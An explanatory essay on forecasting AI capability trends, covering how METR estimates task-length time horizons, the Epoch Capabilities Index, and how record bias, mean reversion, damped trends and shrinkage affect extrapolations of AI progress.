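The Remote Labor Index, which appeared seven months later, is a fair test of Erdil's claim about straight lines, and the claim held on this test. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* cited the index's first result to stress that AI agents failed at 97% of real remote work. If a forecaster had assumed a score of zero three years earlier and drawn a straight line to the first result of 2.5%, the line would have taken another 47 years to reach 41.3%. The best agent reached that score in 13 months.

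The case is weaker against forecasters who expect scores to rise quickly from the floor. The FrontierMath record was 2% when the 2025 survey opened, and the median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. A new model raised the record to 24% while the survey was still open, which helped some respondents.

Erdil also expects abrupt jumps in ability. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for them in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found little evidence of any. Progress was mostly continuous and broad. But they chose tasks that language models can address, which leaves out many of the tasks Erdil has in mind. A score can also rise quickly from the floor without a jump in ability, as it did in the bell-curve example, from 2.3% to 50% in two years.

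Erdil instead starts from the resources a task should require. He assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's takes between about 10^30 operations, the most researchers could have used so far, and 10^45, an upper limit based on evolution. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If researchers' total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%. This method still works when every score is zero, but its result depends on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 10^36, the same calculation would give 50%.

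## Choosing the measure: the length of task an AI can complete

Many forecasters have turned from test scores to METR's time horizon, partly because a percentage score cannot go above 100%, while task length has no upper limit. The time horizon's units are also familiar, since most people have some idea of what an hour's or a week's work involves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

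Each time horizon on METR's chart is an estimate, which METR calculates by fitting a curve to one AI's successes and failures. The forecaster then fits a line to these estimates. Either model can be misspecified, and errors in the curve become errors in the data for the line.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The Time Horizon 1.1 test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

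An AI then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the AI's probability of success on a task of length t. The curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and implies nothing about whether progress levels off over time. The fit produces two numbers for each AI. One is h, the task length at which p is 50%, which is the time horizon. The other is β, which controls how steeply success falls with length. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other probability p:

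h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows two AIs that both have a 50% horizon of one hour but differ in β.

| Task length | Success rate if β = 0.6 | Success rate if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 3% |
| *80% horizon* | *6 minutes* | *19 minutes* |

The last step is to fit a least-squares line to log h against the AI's release date and extrapolate it. The line's slope gives the doubling time. The choice of which AIs to include is a separate source of error.

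An AI's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. On tasks that AIs complete, METR finds them typically several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

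### Errors per step

METR chose task length partly because AI agents seemed to struggle less with single steps than with stringing many together. A toy model shows why this could make the horizon grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and at each step the AI makes a fatal mistake with probability q, independently of the other steps. It completes the task with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to one half gives

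n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 0.693 / q

so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

| Error rate per step | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% |
| 0.125% | 554 steps | 88% |

If developers halve the remaining errors at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially while the score on the 100-step tasks flattens towards 100%, so the same progress looks like a slowdown when measured by the score. The toy model gives no reason to expect errors to halve at a steady pace, but a forecaster must assume this to extend the trend in the horizon.

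The toy model also wrongly implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, roughly a tenfold difference. The AI failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than the toy model predicts. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes would fit the toy model even less well, because its errors would no longer accumulate with every step.

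### When the success curve has the wrong shape

Barry (2026), in a research note for METR, tested how much the horizons depend on the form of the success curve. A steep logistic curve gives a probability of success very close to 100% on very short tasks, but real AIs occasionally fail even trivial ones. Maximum likelihood penalises these failures heavily, because each one adds ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, where p is the probability of success given by the curve. This is −2.3 if p is 90% and −6.9 if p is 99.9%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted slope shallower, and for a capable AI a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

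To show the size of the effect, Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR (2026) noted that an AI's 80% horizon can also fall if it improves on tasks it rarely completes. These effects occur because the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately.

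METR had also mistakenly made the curves too shallow. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalized large values of β. This raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs and tended to lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. Some used a single slope for all AIs, some allowed a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks, and some smoothed the data without any formula. The table shows how these and other changes affect the results for recent AIs.

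| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Allowing for noise in the human times | about 30% lower (possibly 0% to 60%) | about 20% higher (possibly 0% to 50%) |
| Capping every task length at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | less effect |
| Leaving out tasks available to the public | mostly within 10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | somewhat lower for most |

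The drop for Opus 4.6 in the last row, from about 12 hours to about 7, comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for the previous Claude model to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals already include this uncertainty.

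Barry also tested the curves' predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting each AI's success on the missing family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all AIs predicted best. Fitting a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information. A straight trend line can forecast better than a correct but more complicated curve for the same reason.

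### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor k has no effect on the doubling time, because log(kh) = log k + log h. The line moves up or down without changing slope. The date at which it reaches any given length moves by

doubling time × log₂ k

For example, ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, which is 1.2 doublings. That shifts dates by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by about eight if they double every seven. METR made this argument when it published the trend in 2025, saying that even a tenfold error in the horizons would change arrival times by only about two years. At the more recent pace, it would be one year. But a forecast of the horizon on a fixed date would still be wrong by the full factor of 2.3 or 10.

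Some of the known errors bias estimated horizons in opposite directions. METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Noise in the human times inflates the horizons of the most capable AIs, because the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. Barry estimates that four in five individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. METR also thinks its times are generally too long for someone who knows the project, because the people it hires start without any context.

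An error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend line. Suppose measured horizons double ten times in 36 months, for a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the first horizon is correct but the latest should be 30% lower, which is Barry's rough estimate for noise, the true growth is about 9.5 doublings and the doubling time is 3.8 months. The slope changes by only about 5% because a 30% error is small compared with ten doublings. A fixed percentage error at one end has less effect when the record is longer or growth is faster.

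ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one such error. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. The measured times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart implies. If the people on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the shortest, a series with ten measured doublings would have eleven actual ones, and the doubling time would be about 3.3 months instead of 3.6.

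### From three minutes to thirty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. In the formula for p, they replaced log t with f(log t), where f converts human time into difficulty for AI. They made f a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease and be the same for every AI. Under METR's assumption, f would be a straight line.

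They found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AIs than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On results held out of the fit, curves based on f predicted success better than logistic curves with a single slope, which had beaten METR's version on 11 of 12 measures.

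An AI series whose ability improved steadily would cross the flat stretch quickly, so its horizon would seem to surge and then slow down with no change in the underlying progress. GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, was inside the flat stretch, so part of the rapid growth after its release in 2023 may have come from crossing it. The flat stretch cannot explain all of the growth, since horizons have kept growing quickly at lengths of many hours, far above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart.

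The larger risk is at task lengths that METR has yet to test. The horizon will jump if one-month tasks are hardly harder for AI than one-week tasks, but progress will appear to stall if they are much harder, for instance because they require an AI to learn from its work as it goes. Extending a straight line on a log scale assumes that neither will happen, and data from shorter tasks cannot show whether either will.

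### When the tasks run out

To find the length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and called for much longer ones. Estimates for the best AIs had already become imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was more than four times the estimate.

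Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, was the first attempt to fix this. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent AIs. About three weeks later, in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and the interval was wide again. Its upper end was 66 hours, although no task in the set is longer than 30 hours.

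Once an AI completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve may cross 50% at a length beyond any task in the set. Where it crosses then depends largely on its slope, which depends heavily on the short tasks. The resulting estimate is itself an extrapolation, even if a forecaster treats it as data. A percentage score visibly plateaus when it saturates, whereas the estimates from a saturated task set become erratic and their intervals widen, but the trend line can keep rising through them.

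Cotra, who works at METR, said in March 2026 that it was very hard to distinguish between levels of ability in this range, and that the longest tasks more often had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. Measuring these times is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing people on thirty new week-long tasks would take about 120 weeks of skilled work.

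In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR published the second repair to the measure, under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the update added more open-ended tasks and others estimated to take people far longer than any in the first version. The 3.6-month doubling time and the work-week tasks that Faisal reported come from this update.

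In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was around 40. The horizon reached about a work week, or 40 hours, with more than a month of the year left, which put it near the 80th percentile. The change of task set makes the comparison inexact, but the simple extrapolation was too low by about a factor of two.

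### Work without quick feedback

The tasks on METR's chart have clear instructions and a result that software can check. The November update also tested AIs on other kinds of work. In one exercise, the AIs designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

One explanation is how developers train the systems. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries many solutions and is trained to repeat what succeeds, so the method works best where a computer can immediately check whether a solution works. This is easy for code and mathematics, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress, the three metrics that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warned that the speed-up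 might be smaller where answers are harder to check.

METR accepts most of this. In its answers to common questions, it explains that a horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could, that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that AI results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. But it argues that the trend is similar across domains even if the level is not. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, and in its original paper it reported one on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, though with a shorter doubling time.

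A critic of the chart, replying to this argument in Transformer, objected that the other tests are not independent evidence, because many use human times that annotators guessed, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This objection makes the agreement between the tests weaker evidence that METR's trend holds in ordinary work, but it gives no reason to expect any particular alternative trend there.

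Measurements from inside AI companies could be more conclusive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, the internal trend would simply lag the benchmark trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If so, even a perfect forecast of METR's chart would become a steadily worse forecast of office work.

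Naam's ratios are probably less firm than they look. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting from another index, so METR did not measure them directly, and 80% horizons are very sensitive to the success curve. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in real work may be impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other, an AI must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this alone makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter. METR excludes such requests from its test by design, so an AI with the same ability in both settings could still show a large gap.

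### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, the index of many tests that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated to 2028. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university entrance exams. Each AI has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

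p = σ(a(C − D))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong AIs from weak ones. Since AIs overlap on many tests, Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones saturate and keep every AI on one scale. It can also calculate the index for a single field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In mathematics alone Astra scores 170, a record, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A single trend line for "AI capability" averages over such differences.

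The drawback is that an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving *a*, would leave the predicted scores the same, so it is meaningless to call Astra 1% more capable than Fable 5.1. No ECI score marks the point at which an AI would meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

The choice of scale also affects the shape of a trend. If an AI's ability C rises by 10 points every year, the trend is a straight line. Suppose ability is instead measured as 2^(C/10), with the difficulties converted in the same way and the formula adjusted to match. The new scale ranks every AI in the same order and predicts exactly the same test scores, but ability now doubles every year. No test result can show which scale is the real one, so whether progress is linear or exponential depends on a convention.

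Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. To tell whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall", one needs an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis thinks benchmark data can usually show which of two AIs is better but not by how much, since a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in ability, or the reverse.

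Claims that progress has sped up are especially vulnerable to this objection. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR compared Anthropic's progress on the ECI before and after October 2025. If a point at the top of the index is worth half as much as a point lower down, the doubling disappears. However, Epoch AI found acceleration on three separate metrics, which makes it less likely that the speed-up is purely an artefact of one scale.

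Time horizons avoid part of the problem because they measure tasks by how long people take to complete them. Researchers can check whether the best AI completes half of the week-long tasks in a set, or whether horizons double every 3.6 months, without any scale of ability. Neither finding supports the claim that AI *ability* doubles every 3.6 months, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is direct evidence that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty.

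Even so, a forecaster who extends a straight line on a log scale is assuming exponential growth. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the horizons of AIs released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The choice is less clear on later data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found four curves that fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

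## Choosing the points: selection and regression to the mean

Once forecasters have a measure, they choose which results to plot, and most draw their line only through AIs that beat every earlier one. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gave new estimates for 14 AIs, 11 of which were the best measured at their release. When the newest point is far above the old line, someone usually predicts "regression to the mean" or "mean reversion". People use these terms for three different things, which lead to very different forecasts.

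### Three meanings of mean reversion

Suppose task length has long doubled every seven months, which is 1.7 doublings a year. Last year it grew by 3.4 doublings, from 1 hour to 10.6 hours. At the old rate it would have reached 3.2 hours.

*Record bias* means that the 10.6-hour measurement is partly luck, so the AI's true task length is shorter. *Growth-rate reversion* means that the measurement is accurate, but growth will slow to its long-run average. *Level reversion* means that the series will return to its old trend line, so growth will be slower than average until it does. The table is based on the assumptions that luck accounts for half a doubling of the latest measurement under record bias, and that the other two kinds of reversion are complete within a year.

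| Assumption | True length today | Length in a year | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversion | 10.6 hours | 111 hours | Fast years follow fast years |
| Record bias | 7.5 hours | 56 hours | The same AI scores lower when tested again |
| Growth-rate reversion | 10.6 hours | 34 hours | Ordinary years follow fast ones, but the gain remains |
| Level reversion | 10.6 hours | 10.6 hours | Growth is below average until the gap to the old line closes |

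Record bias and level reversion can look alike on a chart of records, because the chart can never go down. After a lucky record, the next few AIs may be truly better but score lower, so they don't appear. The chart shows a gap and then a small step, as it would if the series were returning to its trend line. Retesting the record-holder on new tasks can separate the two explanations. Level reversion doesn't occur if the series is a random walk with drift, because each shock permanently shifts all later values.

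### How much luck a record contains

If several AIs have the same ability and their measurements have normally distributed errors, the best score among them is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of AIs.

| Equal AIs | Average excess, in standard deviations | Excess in doublings | Effect on task length | Head start at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 22% too long | 1.0 month |
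| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 50% too long | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 70% too long | 2.8 months |

Half a doubling is a realistic amount of noise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. The interval for GPT-5 implies 0.52.

These intervals probably exaggerate the luck that matters for records. Every AI attempts the same tasks, so a task set that happens to be easy raises all the scores together and gives no AI an advantage. But METR calculates each AI's interval separately, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026) explains. AIs are also rarely equal, and one that is a full doubling ahead of its rivals will usually come top without any luck. Rapid progress therefore reduces record bias, because fewer AIs are close to the frontier at any one time.

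METR has published two sets of repeat measurements that give a rough check for regression to the mean. When it changed the software for running its tests, it retested five AIs on the original tasks. Of the three that had held the record in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes to 59, o3 from 94 to 78, and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. The average fell slightly, partly because of the software, since METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old version. The retest can only detect luck in the attempts, because the tasks stayed the same.

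The second set used the revised tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. Opus 4.5, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all held the record, and all four estimates rose, by 7% to 55%, whereas record bias would lead us to expect them to fall. This is a weak test, because about two-thirds of the tasks were in both versions and the new tasks may have suited recent AIs better. Still, neither exercise suggests that the 2025 records were as much as 50% too long.

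### When the luck grows

A constant excess shifts the line without changing its slope. If the noise grows, the excess grows with it, and the slope changes.

Suppose task length truly doubles every four months, which is six doublings in two years. At each date, the highest score among five equally capable AIs sets the record, and the noise in their scores rises steadily from 0.25 doublings to 1 over the two years. The record is too high by an average of 0.29 doublings at the start and 1.16 at the end, so the chart shows 6.87 doublings instead of six, and a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of four. A forecast that extends this line for another two years is about two doublings too high, or a factor of four.

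Noise in METR's measurements has grown recently. The published interval for o3, released in April 2025, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the interval Cotra quotes, 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 0.9. The standard least-squares fit gives both points equal weight. One remedy is to weight each point by the inverse of its squared standard error, so that the Opus 4.6 point would count about a fifth as much as the o3 point. Another is to test the record-setting AI again on new tasks and plot only the second score. Luck in the first test still affects which AI is plotted, but it doesn't bias the second score upward.

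### Which AIs get measured

AIs that would have set records may also be missing from the chart. METR warns that its results do not include all of the most capable AIs. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has limited capacity. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent AIs without a published task length.

AIs missing from the data make the trend line too low or too late. Suppose task length doubles every four months for two years, but the best AI METR measured at the end of that period was half a doubling behind the best AI that existed. The chart then shows 5.5 doublings instead of six, and a doubling time of about 4.4 months. This error is in the opposite direction to record bias, so the two could partly cancel.

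A trend can be biased if an AI's result affects whether it appears on the chart. If METR published only impressive results, the chart would be biased upwards. METR's policy of publishing every estimate it can stand behind for a public AI prevents this. But reliable estimates are hardest to obtain for the strongest AIs, because METR runs out of tasks that are difficult enough. Any AIs missing for that reason would be disproportionately strong, so the end of the trend line would be too low.

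Leaving out weak AIs does less harm. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 AIs it had measured before. It skipped some because they were no longer available or needed substantial changes to the test software, and others because they were far from the frontier at release and so unlikely to affect the trend.

### Which tasks get measured

The choice of tasks can change the slope of a trend. When METR revised its task set, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the growth forecast over two years by a factor of about 2.2.

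METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this is a natural result of updating a task set without a rigid rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new set better overall. Neither set is a random sample of a larger population of work, so there is no true slope to check the two figures against.

A few tasks can have a large effect where tasks are scarce. The original set had only 14 tasks that would take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best AIs were improving for much of 2025. That is seven tasks per doubling of length, so solving one more of them raises an AI's estimated task length by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Solving two more raises the estimate as much as a month of progress would at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

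AI companies also train heavily on the kinds of work in METR's set. Most of the tasks are private, but descriptions of many are public, so a company that wanted a better result could commission similar cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises and train on those. Even a company that isn't aiming at METR's chart has reason to do this kind of training, because the skills are commercially valuable.

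Training an AI on tasks like those in a benchmark makes it truly better at them, so a repeat test would not expose the effect. But the slope of the trend then no longer reflects general ability alone. Suppose general ability grows by two doublings a year, and extra training on METR-like tasks adds one more doubling in a single year before running out. The chart shows a doubling time of four months in that year and six months in the next. Someone who saw only the chart would think AI progress had slowed, even though general ability had grown steadily. However, targeted training could explain a trend that has lasted for years only if companies kept increasing its effect at a steady rate.

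### Growth rates that fall back

Economists have the best evidence on how growth rates revert to the mean, because they can compare many countries over many decades. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013) uses growth in income per head in one decade to predict growth in the next, for up to 142 countries. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a country growing one percentage point faster than another keeps its whole lead in the next decade, as simple extrapolation assumes. A coefficient of 0 would mean that past growth has no predictive value. The estimates for adjacent decades range from 0.2 to 0.38, and growth in one decade accounts for only 6% to 13% of the variation in the next.

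They applied the result to China, whose income per head had been growing by 9.7% a year. If that continued, the economy would grow from about $9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. A regression on other countries' experience predicted growth of 3.9% a year and an economy of about $20 trillion. According to official figures, China's income per head grew by 5% to 6% a year over the first decade, close to the 5% that one of the regressions predicted for that period.

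Professional forecasters did not allow for enough regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers compared the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for 2014 to 2018 with growth in the previous decade and found a coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient for actual growth in an earlier period of similar length was 0.26.

Extrapolation can look very accurate when growth is already near its average. Denmark's income per head grew by 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916, and extending that rate from 1910 gives a forecast for 2010 within 1% of the actual figure. But the average across countries is about 2%, so a forecast that assumed complete reversion to the mean would have done nearly as well. The two methods give clearly different forecasts only when growth is unusually fast or slow, and in those cases assuming reversion was almost always more accurate.

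Two of their other findings complicate the comparison with AI. Booms lasted longer than slumps, with an average coefficient of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Reversion could also be abrupt. Brazil grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then had no growth per head for 22 years, so a forecast of a gradual return to the average would have been far off.

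Unlike the data on the 142 countries, the AI data cover one frontier over a few years, so a forecaster cannot estimate how much of a fast year's growth usually carries over to later years. The average that growth should return to is also unclear, and could be the rate since 2019, the rate of some earlier technology, or zero.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters often assume that growth fades towards zero. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a method for this, the *damped trend*. If S is the current level of a series and T is its recent growth per period, the forecast for m periods ahead is

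S + T × (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If it is smaller, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast flattens at S + Tφ/(1 − φ).

On a log scale, an AI series that doubles every four months has a T of 0.25 doublings a month. With φ at 0.9, it would grow by 1.6 doublings over the next year instead of three, and by no more than 2.25 doublings in total. A task length that is 10 hours now would never exceed about 48 hours. Even a modest-looking φ implies a ceiling that few people extrapolating AI trends would accept without an argument.

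Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series, including company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. They hid the last 6 to 18 values of each, fitted the models to the rest and compared the forecasts with the hidden values. The table shows the average percentage error.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
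| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| *All forecasts* | *16.2%* | *18.1%* |

The advantage came mainly from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. In a subset of 111 series examined by type, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of those, and the two methods were about equally accurate. A rival system that damped every series made long-range forecasts that were far too low when trends were strong. Gardner and McKenzie called that strategy "overly conservative".

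Gardner nevertheless concluded in a later review, *Exponential smoothing*, that applying a damped trend to every series is still hard to beat. The two statements are compatible because the data determine φ. He and McKenzie showed in *Why the damped trend works* that fitting the method amounts to choosing automatically among models that range from a random walk to a fixed trend. When the trend is strong and steady, the fitted φ is close to 1 and the forecast is nearly a straight line.

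AI series have strong trends and are usually forecast several years ahead, so they resemble the yearly business series more than the erratic monthly ones. The evidence from business forecasting therefore supports caution about erratic growth, but gives little reason to damp the main AI trends heavily.

### Shrinking the recent rate

*Shrinkage* is a milder correction. The forecaster moves a noisy estimate part of the way towards a more stable one. For growth rates,

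r = w × r_recent + (1 − w) × r_long

where r_recent and r_long are the recent and long-run rates in doublings a year, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With a long-run rate of 1.7, a recent rate of 3.4 and equal weights, r is 2.55 doublings a year, or one doubling every 4.7 months. Averaging the doubling times themselves, about 7.1 and 3.5 months, would give 5.3 months. The rates are the right thing to average, because the forecast on a log scale is proportional to the rate.

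A standard formula for the weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the recent rate and τ is the typical size of real differences between the growth rate of one period and the long-run rate. If the recent rate is poorly measured, s is large and w is small. If real changes in growth are common and large, τ is large and w is close to 1.

METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 is about 2.8 doublings a year, and its interval implies that s is about 0.3. If τ is 1, then w is 0.92 and the forecaster should hardly shrink the rate. If τ is 0.3, then w is about 0.5. Pritchett and Summers could learn how much growth rates vary by comparing countries. With a single AI series, the forecaster has to choose τ mostly by judgement, though the formula makes that assumption explicit.

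The recent rate has been hard to estimate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, compared with about 210 historically. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since the start of 2024 at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 on the revised ones. These recent estimates range from about 2 to more than 4 doublings a year, depending on the months, AIs and tasks included. Some of that variation is noise, which is the argument for shrinkage, but the later figures also reflected real acceleration.

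### The slowdown that did not come

A forecaster using these rules in late 2025 could have started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a task length of 5.3 hours, and forecast a year ahead.

| Growth assumed | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate only | 7.1 months | 17 hours |
| Equal weights | 4.7 months | 31 hours |
| Recent rate only | 3.5 months | 56 hours |

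The best AI's task length reached about 40 hours. The equal-weights forecast was too low by about a quarter, the long-run forecast was too low by more than half, and the forecast from the recent rate was too high. The comparison is rough, but METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months in November shows that growth had not returned to its old pace.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, expected progress to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by 2027 at the latest. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and the essay argued that they could not keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their budgets. Under this forecast, the growth rate would revert but the level would not, since AIs would keep the roughly tenfold gain from two years of faster growth. The essay also said that progress might speed up instead.

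The cause of fast growth can matter more for a forecast than the average past growth rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A boost from a one-time change in spending should fade, but a boost from AI helping to develop better AI could persist or grow, which would make the long-run average a poor guide to future growth.

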